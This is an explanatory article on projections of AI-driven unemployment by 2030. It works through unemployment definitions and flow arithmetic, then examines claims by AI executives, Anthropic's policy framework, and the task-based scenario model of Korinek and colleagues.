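# Forecasts of AI-driven unemployment in the West by 2030, and how to judge projections made by AI companies

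## What an unemployment rate of 10 or 20 percent means

The unemployment rate is the percentage of the labor force that has no job and is looking for one. Most predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) and work give a value for this rate at some date. Economists have long worried that machines would displace workers. David Ricardo conceded in 1821 that machinery could harm the workers it replaced, and John Maynard Keynes popularized the term "technological unemployment" in 1930. More recently, AI systems have begun to do office and professional work, and some of the highest unemployment forecasts have come from the people who build those systems. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could push US unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working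 paper from Anthropic's own institute, modeled the US economy to 2030 and arrived at 11.9 percent unemployment in the most extreme of its three scenarios.

### Who counts as unemployed

The US rate comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *The Employment Situation* (2026), sorts everyone aged 16 and over into three groups. Anyone who did any paid work in the survey week is employed. People without work are unemployed only if they were available for a job and had made specific efforts to find one in the previous four weeks, though those who expect to be recalled from a layoff need not have searched. Everyone else is outside the labor force, including retirees, most students, stay-at-home parents, and people who would like a job but have stopped looking.

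The labor force is the employed plus the unemployed. The unemployment rate is the unemployed as a percentage of the labor force, and the labor force participation rate is the labor force as a percentage of the adult population. Receiving unemployment benefits does not affect whether a person is counted as unemployed. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, uses the International Labour Organization's definition, which, like the American one, requires an active job search within the previous four weeks, so the American and European rates measure nearly the same thing.

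If 10 of the 100 people in a town's labor force are unemployed, the unemployment rate is 10 percent. If two of the ten then stop looking for work, the town has 8 unemployed people in a labor force of 98, and the rate drops to 8.2 percent although nobody has found a job.

*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey 2026) reports that US employers cut 6,000 jobs on balance in November 2026, yet the unemployment rate fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent because the labor force shrank by about 178,000. In October, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had counted 7.07 million unemployed people in a labor force of 170.68 million, a rate of 4.14 percent. Removing 178,000 unemployed people from both numbers lowers the rate to 4.04 percent, which is enough on its own to produce the published fall. The actual movements were more complicated, since 178,000 is a net figure and some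 of those who left will have had jobs. The number is also small for the household survey, in which the Bureau regards a monthly change in employment as statistically significant only above about 650,000.

Many people fall just outside the definition of unemployment. In October, 6.0 million Americans outside the labor force said they wanted a job. Counting them as unemployed would raise the rate from 4.1 percent to 7.4 percent. Another 4.8 million people were working part time because they could not get full-time hours, and they count as employed. A software engineer who lost a salaried job and did a few hours of freelance work in the survey week would also count as employed.

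The 11.9 percent figure comes from a model in which nobody leaves the labor force, and every worker who loses a job stays unemployed until hired. Korinek and colleagues, who built the model, acknowledge that when work shifted between occupations in the past, much of the adjustment came from people entering and leaving the labor force. In today's labor force, 11.9 percent is about 20.3 million unemployed people, some 13.8 million more than at the model's normal rate of 3.8 percent. If a quarter of those additional people stopped looking for work, the official rate would be about 10.1 percent and the participation rate more than a point lower, even though the same amount of work had been lost. Anyone who checks a projection against the official rate therefore has to look at participation as well.

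### How high 10 and 20 percent are

The US unemployment rate of 4.0 percent is low by historical standards. Britain's rate was 4.6 percent in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026), which also reports a warning from the Office for National Statistics that changes to its survey make short-term movements less certain. The euro area average was 6.6 percent in October 2026, according to Eurostat's *Euro area unemployment at 6.6%* (2026), with rates of 4.1 percent in Germany, 8.3 percent in France and 10.3 percent in Spain. Finland's rate was 10.5 percent, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Avro Bölgesi'nde işsizlik ekimde yüzde 6,6'ya yükseldi* (2026). Unemployment is therefore already around 10 percent in parts of the West, for reasons that need not involve AI, but the same rate in the United States would be a major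 change from the current 4.0 percent.

The US labor force is about 170.5 million, so an unemployment rate of 10 percent would mean 17 million unemployed people and 20 percent would mean 34 million, compared with about 7 million now. Eurostat counts 11.6 million unemployed people in the euro area, which implies a labor force of roughly 176 million. Rates of 10 and 20 percent there would mean about 18 million and 35 million unemployed.

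Since the Second World War, the monthly US unemployment rate has reached 10 percent in three episodes. It peaked at 10.8 percent in late 1982. In October 2009, after the financial crisis, it was 10.1 percent according to *Job flows, demographics and the Great Recession* (the Bureau of Labor Statistics has since revised the figure to 10.0). In April 2020, as governments closed businesses to slow Covid-19, it jumped to nearly 15 percent, but most of the unemployed were on temporary layoff, and the rate was below 7 percent by the end of the year. Annual averages are lower than monthly peaks. Korinek and colleagues put the annual peaks at slightly below 10 percent after the financial crisis and about 8 percent in the pandemic, and compare their own figure of 11.9 percent with these.

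The United States last had 20 percent unemployment during the Great Depression. The monthly survey did not exist yet, but economists estimate that the rate was about 25 percent in 1933. More recently, unemployment in both Spain and Greece exceeded 25 percent in 2013, during the debt crisis after 2010. Both countries recovered slowly. Greece's rate was down to 7.7 percent in October 2026, and Spain's is still above 10 percent.

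Every one of these peaks came with a collapse in output. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, unemployment is 11.9 percent, but the economy produces 32 percent more than it would have without AI. No Western country has experienced that combination, so past peaks give a fair idea of how many people 10 or 20 percent is but are a poor guide to what else would be happening in the economy.

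A rate for one group is also easy to confuse with the rate for the whole economy. In the extreme scenario, 17.9 percent of workers from cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) are unemployed. "Nearly one in five" correctly describes that group, but it does not mean that the national unemployment rate has reached 20 percent.

### How a labor market gets there

Unemployment is a pool with people constantly entering and leaving it. Call the share of employed people who become unemployed each month the separation rate, *s*, and the share of unemployed people who find work each month the job-finding rate, *f*. If *u* is the unemployment rate as a fraction, then in a given month *s* × (1 − *u*) of the labor force enters the pool and *f* × *u* leaves it. The pool stops growing or shrinking when the two are equal:

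*s* × (1 − *u*) = *f* × *u*, which rearranges to ***u* = *s* / (*s* + *f*)**.

Korinek and colleagues set normal conditions in the United States at *s* = 0.92 percent and *f* = 23 percent a month. The formula then gives an unemployment rate of 0.92 / 23.92, or 3.8 percent. Solving the formula for *s* or *f* gives the flow that a higher rate requires. The table changes one flow at a time and keeps the other at its normal value. Its last column is the average length of a spell of unemployment, which is 1 / *f* months when the job-finding rate is constant.

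| Unemployment rate | Unemployed people, US | Separation rate needed, if *f* stays at 23% | Job-finding rate needed, if *s* stays at 0.92% | Average spell at that job-finding rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 6.5 million | 0.92% | 23% | 4 months |
| 10% | 17 million | 2.6% | 8.3% | 12 months |
| 11.9% | 20 million | 3.1% | 6.8% | 15 months |
| 20% | 34 million | 5.8% | 3.7% | 27 months |

At the normal separation rate, about 1.5 million Americans enter unemployment each month. To hold the unemployment rate at 20 percent through job losses alone, nearly 8 million would have to enter each month. The rate could also stay at 20 percent with job losses at their normal rate if people who lost their jobs took more than two years, on average, to find another. Workers displaced by AI might search for that long if they could not easily change occupations.

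A mixture of the two is more realistic. The unemployment rate depends only on the ratio of *s* to *f*, which is normally 1 to 25. Unemployment of 10 percent requires a ratio of 1 to 9, which is 2.8 times the normal ratio, and 20 percent requires 1 to 4, which is more than six times the normal ratio.

*Dynamic Beveridge Curve Accounting* (2020) estimates that in the recession that began in December 2007, the monthly probability of finding a job fell by about 50 percent and the probability of losing one rose by about 50 percent. Together those changes triple the ratio of job loss to job finding, which from today's starting point would give an unemployment rate of 10.7 percent. That somewhat overstates the recession's effect, because the two extremes did not fully coincide. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2010) described job losses as already subsiding while the rate at which people left unemployment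 was still at a historic low. To reach 10 percent, AI would have to disturb American hiring and firing about as much as the worst financial crisis in 75 years did. To reach 20 percent, it would have to shift the ratio about twice as far, for instance by making job loss two and a half times as common and cutting the chance of finding a job by 60 percent.

Economists disagree somewhat about whether layoffs or weak hiring contributed more to the rise in unemployment after 2007. *Job flows, demographics and the Great Recession* attributes the larger part to weak hiring, while treating job loss as important too. Elsby and colleagues stress layoffs. Total departures from jobs can fall in a recession even as layoffs rise, as they did then, because people stop quitting to take better jobs, so *s* has to count only moves into unemployment. Hiring deserves as much attention as the layoffs that make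 the news. Heather Long, the chief economist of Navy Federal Credit Union, described the labor market of November 2026 to Rainey's readers as "low hire, low fire", and such a market can have the same unemployment rate as one where many people lose and find jobs. *A general methodology to measure labour market dynamics* (2021) cites a comparison of Portugal and the United States between 1983 and 1995, when their average unemployment rates were similar although Americans lost and found jobs far more often.

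The levels of *s* and *f* depend on how they are measured. *Beveridgean Unemployment Gap* (2019) gives US averages for 1951 to 2019 of 3.4 percent for separations and 58.7 percent for job finding. These are several times the 0.92 and 23 above, but the formula still produces an ordinary unemployment rate of 5.5 percent. Proportional changes are more comparable across methods than levels are, and the comparison with 2008 to 2010 relies on that.

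The formula gives the rate at which unemployment settles if *s* and *f* stay constant. Each month the gap between the actual rate and this settled rate shrinks by a fraction *s* + *f*. In the United States this is fast. *$u^* = \sqrt{uv}$* (2022) reports that about half of the gap closes within a month and about 90 percent within a quarter, so economists can usually treat the two rates as the same. That approximation fails if AI makes jobs hard to find. With *s* at 0.92 percent and *f* down to 3.7 percent, only 4.6 percent of the gap closes each month. If job finding collapsed to that level overnight, unemployment would be about 11 percent after one year and 15 percent after two, still short of its eventual 20. For unemployment to reach 20 percent by 2030 without a wave of layoffs, hiring would therefore have to break down years earlier. Layoffs would raise unemployment faster. With *s* at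 5.8 percent and no fall in *f*, it would cover most of the distance to 20 percent within eight months.

The formula treats every unemployed person as having lost or left a job, but in October 2026 more than two in five unemployed Americans were entering the labor force for the first time or returning to it. Unemployment can therefore rise without more layoffs if employers stop hiring graduates.

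### Forecasts, scenarios and causes

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability, whereas a scenario describes what would follow if certain assumptions held, without any claim about how likely they are. Korinek and colleagues present three scenarios for 2030, with unemployment rates of 3.9, 4.6 and 11.9 percent. They write, "The scenarios are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them." They claim only that nobody can yet rule out any of the three.

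The scenarios become a forecast only if the reader assigns each one a probability. If the three had chances of 60, 30 and 10 percent, for example, the expected unemployment rate would be 4.9 percent, with a one-in-ten chance of 11.9 percent. Those weights are an illustration with no evidence behind them, but a headline that gives only the 11.9 percent figure in effect treats that scenario as certain. Amodei's statement is closer to a forecast, since it has a range and a date, but "could" leaves the probability open. If unemployment is 5 percent in 2030, a person who said it could reach 20 percent will not strictly have been wrong. A forecast can be checked against the outcome in 2030, while a scenario has to be judged by whether its assumptions are plausible and whether the result follows from them.

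The other distinction is between a rise in unemployment and a rise that AI causes. The effect of AI is the difference between the actual economy and the same economy without AI, which nobody can observe. Korinek and colleagues compare their scenarios with a no-AI path on which unemployment stays at 3.8 percent, so AI accounts for 8.1 of the 11.9 points in the extreme scenario. Their scenarios leave out business cycles, but a recession on the scale of 2009 could raise the US rate to 10 percent by 2030 without any effect from AI. Amodei's lower figure would then appear to have come true. In the modest scenario, the effect of AI is a tenth of a point, which is no more than the US rate moved between October and November 2026.

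Causes unrelated to AI can also push the rate down. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker pointed out that with net immigration near zero, average growth of 47,000 jobs a month is by most estimates enough to keep unemployment from rising. AI itself also adds jobs as well as eliminating them, at least for now. Rainey credits the heavy investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November, and any account of AI's effect on unemployment should include those jobs too.

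## What AI companies have projected

### The May 2025 interview

In an interview with the news site Axios, Dario Amodei said that within one to five years AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and "spike unemployment to 10-20%", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column, subtitled "A white-collar bloodbath". That wording is the reporters' paraphrase. His closest direct quote describes a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10 percent a year, the budget balances, and "20% of people don't have jobs." He presumably meant 20 percent of the people who want work, since about two in five American adults already have no job and most of them do not want one.

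Neither number came with a calculation. Amodei did not state how many entry-level white-collar jobs there are, or how many of the people who lost one would find other work. The column described a sequence in which AI companies improve their models until "agents", AI systems that carry out whole pieces of work on their own, can do what an employee does. Business leaders then stop opening positions and filling vacancies "almost overnight", and start replacing staff.

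The sequence is coherent, but there was little evidence that it had begun. The reporters listed cuts of 6,000 jobs at Microsoft, 1,500 at Walmart and 500 at CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, but quoted only CrowdStrike as citing AI. The cuts total 8,000 jobs, in a country where about 1.5 million people become unemployed in an ordinary month. Anthropic's own research at the time found that most people who used its AI model, Claude, were getting help with their work rather than handing it over. Amodei expected that to change in "as little as a couple of years or less."

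### Counting the jobs

Even without a published calculation, a reader can check whether losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs would produce the projected 10 to 20 percent unemployment.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the interactive companion to the company's September 2026 model, puts 62.2 percent of US workers in cognitive occupations. That group is wider than the technology, finance, law and consulting jobs that Amodei had most in mind, so using it favors his claim. If *e* is the entry-level share of these jobs, losing half of the entry-level jobs removes 0.5 × *e* × 62.2 percent of all jobs. With unemployment at 4.0 percent, 96 percent of the labor force is at work, so the loss is about 0.3 × *e* of the labor force.

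The value of *e* is hard to set because there is no official count of entry-level jobs, and any estimate depends on the definition. Americans under 25 hold about one in eight of all jobs, and those under 35 hold about a third. The table therefore uses a range of values for *e*.

| Entry-level share of cognitive jobs | Jobs lost if half disappear | Unemployment if nobody finds other work | Unemployment if a third find other work |
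|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 million (3.1% of all jobs) | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 10 million (6.2%) | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| 30% | 15 million (9.3%) | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| 40% | 20 million (12.4%) | 15.9% | 12.0% |
| 50% | 25 million (15.6%) | 18.9% | 14.0% |

The last column takes its assumption from the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, white-collar employment falls by more than 20 percent in that scenario. The lost jobs equal about 12 percent of the labor force, but unemployment rises by only 8 points, so other occupations have absorbed roughly a third of the displaced workers by 2030.

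The lower end of Amodei's range, 10 percent unemployment, is possible on his premise that half of entry-level jobs disappear. But if a fifth of cognitive jobs are entry-level, it requires the severe assumption that every displaced worker keeps looking for work and none finds it. The upper end does not follow from his premise. For unemployment to reach 20 percent, about 27 percent of all cognitive jobs would have to disappear with nobody moving to other work. Losing half of entry-level jobs could account for that only if more than half of all cognitive jobs were entry-level. Reaching 20 percent would therefore require AI to eliminate experienced workers' jobs too, or a slump that spreads beyond white-collar work.

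The time span matters as much as the total. Ten million jobs lost over five years is about 170,000 a month, a small addition to the 1.5 million people who already enter unemployment each month. If displaced workers found new jobs at the normal pace, the unemployment rate would settle at about 4.3 percent while the losses continued, up from a normal 3.8 percent. If the same losses all came in one year, the rate would be just under 6 percent. High unemployment therefore depends on displaced workers being unable to get hired, and the interview included no estimate of that.

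The count leaves out new kinds of jobs that AI may create. It also leaves out jobs lost because people who lose good salaries spend less. If that happened on a large scale, the figures in the third column would be too low.

### How other companies answered

Other AI executives had discussed jobs before the interview, usually without giving numbers. In a September 2024 essay, "The Intelligence Age", Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that a lamplighter who could see today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable. He implied that people lose particular jobs to technology and their descendants are glad of it. That may well be true, but it has little bearing on unemployment in 2030. In January 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI would "probably in 2025" be able to work as a mid-level software engineer, and that this would eventually reduce the need for people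 to write code.

Several companies responded to Amodei within weeks. OpenAI's chief operating officer at the time, Brad Lightcap, said on the *Hard Fork* podcast in June 2025 that his company worked with businesses of every kind and had seen no evidence of them replacing entry-level staff wholesale. In "The Gentle Singularity", an essay from the same month, Altman expected whole classes of jobs to go away, while the world grew rich enough to consider policies it could not afford before. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said at a Bloomberg conference that he expected to employ more engineers the following year, because AI let them do more. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on, said in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. He accepted that AI would change everybody's job, but argued a month later that higher productivity destroys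 jobs only when companies run out of new ideas.

These replies do not really answer Amodei's claim. Lightcap was describing what customers had done by mid-2025, whereas Amodei was forecasting the years to 2030. Pichai was speaking for one very profitable company, which can put cheaper engineering to use more easily than most employers can. Huang made the economic argument that Amodei would later have to answer, because he named a condition under which productivity gains do not lead to job losses. Like Amodei, these executives published no calculations, and they did not offer unemployment rates of their own.

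Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, predicted faster automation than Amodei did. Fast Company's *Stop calling it inevitable* reports his prediction that most white-collar work will be fully automated within 12 to 18 months. He made it in a *Financial Times* interview in February 2026, referring to the tasks that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff do at a computer. Automating most of a job's tasks does not necessarily eliminate the job, and Suleyman did not estimate the resulting job losses. His deadline falls between February and August 2027, so readers can check it sooner than most predictions on the subject.

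### Amodei's later statements

Anthropic's official position on the economy was more guarded than its chief executive's. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025), which introduces a set of policy ideas, says of how powerful AI will change the economy, "We are uncertain, and so are external experts." Amodei nevertheless repeated his warning in November 2025, telling the CBS program *60 Minutes* that entry-level consultants, lawyers and financial analysts were at risk (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, 2026).

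He set out his reasons on 26 January 2026 in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. In the passage quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he expects AI to "disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1–5 years", whereas in the interview he spoke of half of them being wiped out. The newer wording is easier to satisfy, because an employer can disrupt a job by changing it beyond recognition and still pay somebody to do it. The end of the forecast period may also have moved, since one to five years from January 2026 runs to early 2031, eight months later than the original range.

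The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes the section on jobs at length. Amodei concedes there that earlier technologies displaced workers and that new work eventually appeared for them. He would "bet pretty strongly against" a repeat, for four reasons:

- **Speed.** AI is improving faster than people and labor markets can adjust.
- **Breadth.** AI covers most kinds of thinking at once, so a displaced analyst who retrains for another office job may find AI there too.
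- **Ability.** AI has been climbing from simpler work to harder work, which threatens to leave behind people who cannot easily move up.
- **Filling gaps.** When a model is bad at something, its developers fix the weakness in the next version, and the niche left for people shrinks.

The fourth reason matters most. Economists who expect a recovery usually assume that people will always do some tasks better than AI. That assumption fails if developers keep automating those tasks.

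Amodei also addresses comparative advantage, the standard reply from trade theory. Two parties gain from trading even if one is better at everything, because each can specialize in what it is relatively good at. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still does better to hire the secretary. Amodei accepts this logic but doubts that it protects anyone's income. If AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, dealing with the person may be more trouble than their work is worth, and even people who keep a job could earn very little, which might not show up in unemployment figures.

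In the same passage, he comes closest to explaining how he arrived at his dates. He thinks AI able to do most or all jobs may arrive in much less than five years, but that many companies will take years to adopt it, and he combines these two judgments to get "1–5 years". He doesn't give a comparable explanation of why the share should be half.

In May 2026 Dario Amodei appeared to change his mind about AI job losses. At an Anthropic event for the financial industry, he said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone does the remaining 10 percent, which "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the remark and explains the idea behind it, the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more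 efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because people found more uses for cheaper power.

Whether the paradox protects jobs depends on how much more people buy. If each worker produces ten times as much, customers must buy ten times as much for the number of workers to stay the same. If they buy only three times as much, seven in ten jobs disappear. Demand for software might grow tenfold, but demand for tax returns is unlikely to. Amodei raised his own doubt almost immediately, saying that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that a system under more strain than usual may show "weird behaviors and this big disruption." He also said that companies can choose to do more with the same staff or the same amount with fewer people, and that doing more "requires creativity."

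In another essay the next month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei rejected the label "prophet of doom", said that Anthropic tries to help its customers do more with the staff they have, and predicted new economic opportunities. But he also wrote that there is a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" despite all these efforts, and that this may be intrinsic to a technology that replicates human thinking so broadly. In a footnote, he named the Jevons paradox and comparative advantage as mechanisms that the pace of AI may overwhelm.

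Amodei's argument was much the same in May and June, although press accounts presented the first as a retreat and the second as a return to alarm. Both times he argued that the usual adjustments exist but that AI may be too fast for them. His prediction did change. The June essay's discussion of jobs gives no unemployment rate, share of jobs or date, but it adds the word "enduring". A labor market can recover from 10 percent unemployment within a few years, as the American one did after 2009, whereas Amodei was now warning of losses from which it might not recover. His phrase "decent possibility" is also hard to check, since it could mean a 20 percent chance or a 50 percent chance.

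### The June 2026 policy framework

Alongside the essay Anthropic (2026) published an *Economic Policy Framework* for the United States. Brookings, the Washington research institute, called the company the first leading AI developer to publish one. Anthropic sorts possible futures by unemployment rate and proposes a response to each:

| Level of disruption | Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
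| Tier 1, baseline economy | about 5%, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts for every American, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for employers who retain and redeploy staff |
| Tier 2, recession-level disruption | about 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically, support for the hardest-hit industries, rules to manage the pace of displacement |
| Tier 3, transformative disruption | "exceeding historical peaks" | Lasting income support, perhaps including a universal basic income, and new taxes on capital, consumption or AI use |

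Anthropic never says that its top tier means 25 percent unemployment, though many readers have come away thinking so. The number appears in Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?*, whose writer noted that US unemployment hit 25 percent in 1933 and inferred that anything unprecedented must presumably be higher. That inference is reasonable, but Anthropic's description of the top tier, unemployment "at levels never before sustained alongside an economy generating record output," allows other readings. Even 12 percent might qualify, because no recession of that depth has coincided with record output. A government that waited for 25 percent would act far later than one that used the postwar peak of nearly 15 percent as its threshold.

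The tiers are triggers for policy and have no probabilities attached. Anthropic writes that it "can't forecast with confidence" where AI will be even a few years from now, and that some displacement may be unavoidable, "though we cannot say how much." It designed the recommendations for AI that already exists or will arrive within about a year. Citing the framework as a company forecast of 10 percent unemployment is therefore a misreading.

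Besides its warning, Anthropic said that at Tier 2 it would support regulation to slow the displacement of workers, provided the rules bind every firm, since a company that slowed down alone would lose its market to others. In the summary of proposals in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic also pledges $200 million for research on economic policy and $150 million for a fellowship program for people early in their careers.

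Anthropic also acknowledges in the framework that people may keep their jobs while their pay and job security decline, so it wants governments to track labor force participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of income as well as unemployment. This makes the unemployment rate a weaker test of all these claims, because a forecaster could be right about the harm to workers but wrong about the rate.

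### McCrory's one-year forecast

On 22 July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, posted an essay on X that many readers took as a rebuttal of the company's chief executive. According to IT之家's *Anthropic首席经济学家：短期内AI不会取代大量工作岗位* (2026), a Chinese news report, his main finding was that AI has so far caused no marked rise in unemployment, even in the occupations most open to automation. He added, in a line Lichtenberg quotes, that he did not think AI would make unemployment "noticeably higher a year from now."

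Unlike the interview, the essay included data. The unemployment rate was 4.2 percent in June, there was about one vacancy for every unemployed person, and the share of people aged 25 to 54 in work was near its highest in decades. Because national figures can miss problems in a few occupations, McCrory also updated an earlier comparison he had made with his colleague Maxim Massenkoff. In the update, unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among everyone else. According to 新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), McCrory also pointed out that advertisements for software engineers had been recovering since May 2025, and faster than the average for other jobs.

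McCrory's one reservation was that young people were finding it harder to get hired in occupations exposed to AI. He thought the evidence was too weak to attribute all of this to AI, because hiring had slowed across the economy since 2022 and a slow market always affects newcomers first.

To explain why such a capable technology had done so little to employment, he began with O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. There is no occupation in it for which Claude handles every task. The remaining tasks, such as coordinating colleagues, meeting people face to face or handling physical objects, limit how much AI can speed up the whole job and make the person who can do them more valuable. Anthropic's usage data also suggested to him that people with more expertise get more out of Claude and recover better when it makes a mistake. He described AI as "labor-augmenting",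 meaning that it multiplies what a worker can do.

McCrory's measurements support the earlier point about the remaining 10 percent of the job, but they don't refute Amodei's strongest argument. They show which tasks AI left to people in 2026, and Amodei claims that developers will keep reducing those tasks. McCrory allowed for this by limiting his judgment to 12 months. He said it would be overturned if unemployment in exposed occupations pulled away from the rest, or if human expertise became less valuable when people work with AI agents. He also accepted that standard economic models would permit far more dramatic outcomes if AI began to automate innovation.

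Amodei's and McCrory's predictions can both come true. Unemployment could be near 4 percent in July 2027 and still reach 10 percent by May 2030, though it would have to rise that much in less than three years. The early part of Amodei's range has already passed without a rise. US unemployment was a little over 4 percent a year after his interview and 4.0 percent in November 2026. McCrory's forecast is easier to check because it specifies a date, a direction and a cause, although "noticeably" is imprecise and people will disagree about how to separate AI from other causes.

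### The September 2026 scenarios

Two months later McCrory and four colleagues co-wrote the working paper with the three scenarios for 2030, in which unemployment is 3.9, 4.6 or 11.9 percent depending on how far AI advances and how widely companies use it. Korinek and colleagues decline to call the scenarios predictions and say that the views are their own and not necessarily Anthropic's. McCrory told Axios that the scenarios were "not predetermined" and were meant to help people plan.

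Anthropic reports that some economists who commented on an early draft thought the most extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the most modest one understated what the data already showed. The company says the extreme scenario would probably require both AI that improves itself and rapid adoption. Korinek expects it to become clear in the next year or two how fast capabilities and adoption are growing, though most of the difference between the scenarios appears only after 2027.

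When the scenarios came out, McCrory still held that AI currently adds to skilled workers' output more than it replaces them. *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来* (赵, 2026) reports that he said this at a Harvard forum on 23 September, where he also estimated that current models could add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth in labor productivity. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reports that his team was studying whether Anthropic could steer its technology toward helping workers, though he said, "I don't actually know if it's possible or not."

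The scenarios are the first calculation Anthropic has published that can be compared with the figures of May 2025, and they support only the bottom of Amodei's range. Even when AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, unemployment in the model is 11.9 percent. The model leaves out recessions, robots taking over physical work, and the further job losses caused when people who lose their jobs spend less. Each of these could push unemployment higher, but a defender of the 20 percent figure would have to show by how much.

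## How much work AI would take over by 2030

In the model behind the September scenarios, Korinek and colleagues first calculate how many cognitive jobs the economy would need once AI does part of the work, then follow the displaced workers as they search for other jobs. The extreme scenario reaches 11.9 percent unemployment only because its numbers are large in both steps. The first step depends on five inputs. Some have a basis in 2026 data, but their 2030 values are assumptions.

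### Jobs as bundles of tasks

In the companion to the paper, Anthropic explains the approach with the example of a nurse whose job continues but whose tasks change. She checks on patients, draws blood, charts vital signs and orders supplies. AI cannot bathe a patient, but it could chart the vital signs without her, which is automation, or help her draft discharge instructions, which is augmentation. It may also create new work for her, such as checking how well an AI system sorts incoming patients by urgency.

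Korinek and colleagues apply the same idea to the whole economy. A task is a type of work, such as reviewing a contract, and an instance is one performance of it, a single contract reviewed. AI spreads one instance at a time, so software may review some contracts while lawyers go on reviewing the rest. Five inputs then describe what AI does:

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
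|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects (*m*) | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Adoption: share of those tasks' instances done with AI (*d*) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Gain in productivity per instance, as a logarithm (*a*) | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automated share: part of AI's work done without a worker (*ψ*) | same as 2030 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New-task ratio: new tasks for people per task automated (*ρ*) | same as 2030 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
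| Share of all instances done with AI (*m* × *d*) | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |

Gains of 0.80, 0.45 and 0.30 mean that AI multiplies productivity on a task by about 2.2, 1.6 and 1.35 respectively. All the affected tasks belong to cognitive occupations, which employ 62.4 percent of workers, so an *m* of 0.50 means that AI would affect four-fifths of cognitive work.

By the figures in the last row, AI took part in about one in seventy of all task instances in the American economy in mid-2026. That share would have to triple by the start of 2030 in the modest scenario and grow more than twentyfold in the extreme one.

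### From tasks to jobs in the extreme scenario

In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 62.4 are in cognitive occupations and 37.6 are in all others, such as construction, nursing assistance and cooking. In the extreme scenario, AI does 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of all the work, equivalent to the work of 30 people.

AI fully automates nine-tenths of that, or 27 workers' worth. People do the other 3 workers' worth with AI's help, which makes them 2.2 times as productive. The same amount of this work would then need only 1.3 workers, but it also becomes cheaper, so customers want more of it and it ends up needing about 2. Altogether, AI removes 28 workers' worth of cognitive work, and no new tasks replace it because the new-task ratio is zero.

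The economy now has 72 workers' worth of work left, 34.4 of it cognitive and 37.6 of it other work. If the 100 workers are divided in proportion to the remaining work, 47.8 end up in cognitive occupations and 52.2 in the others, so cognitive employment falls by 23 percent and other employment rises by 39 percent.

Korinek and colleagues express this in a formula. Let *k* be the labor that an AI-assisted task still needs, as a fraction of what it needed before. In the extreme scenario *k* is 0.67. The fraction of all human work that AI removes is then

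***R* = *m* × *d* × [1 − *ρψ* − (1 − *ψ*) × *k*]**

and employment in the other occupations grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − *R*). With the extreme values, *R* is 0.30 × (1 − 0 − 0.1 × 0.67) = 0.28, and 1 / 0.72 is 1.39. The same method gives a fall in cognitive employment of about 5 percent in the substantial scenario and just under 1 percent in the modest one.

These targets are the levels at which employment would settle if workers could change occupations freely. At the start of 2030, cognitive employment in the simulation is 21.5 percent below its mid-2026 level, close to its target. Whether the people who left cognitive jobs have found other work by then depends on job search and wages, which the second half of the model covers.

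In this example, AI removes 45 percent of cognitive work, but cognitive jobs fall by only 23 percent because the remaining tasks complement the automated ones. A hospital that can chart vital signs almost for free can treat more patients, and each still needs bathing, reassuring and examining. Demand for the work people keep grows in step with the economy. It falls by only half a percent for each percent its price rises, because Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5. Spending therefore shifts toward tasks that remain scarce. The tasks automated in the extreme scenario earned about 16 percent of national income before AI. Once they become cheap, they would earn only about 11 percent if the price of capital did not change, and the difference would go to work that still needs people or older machines. Much of the growth in human work happens inside cognitive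 occupations, so nearly half of the 28 workers' worth of lost work reappears there.

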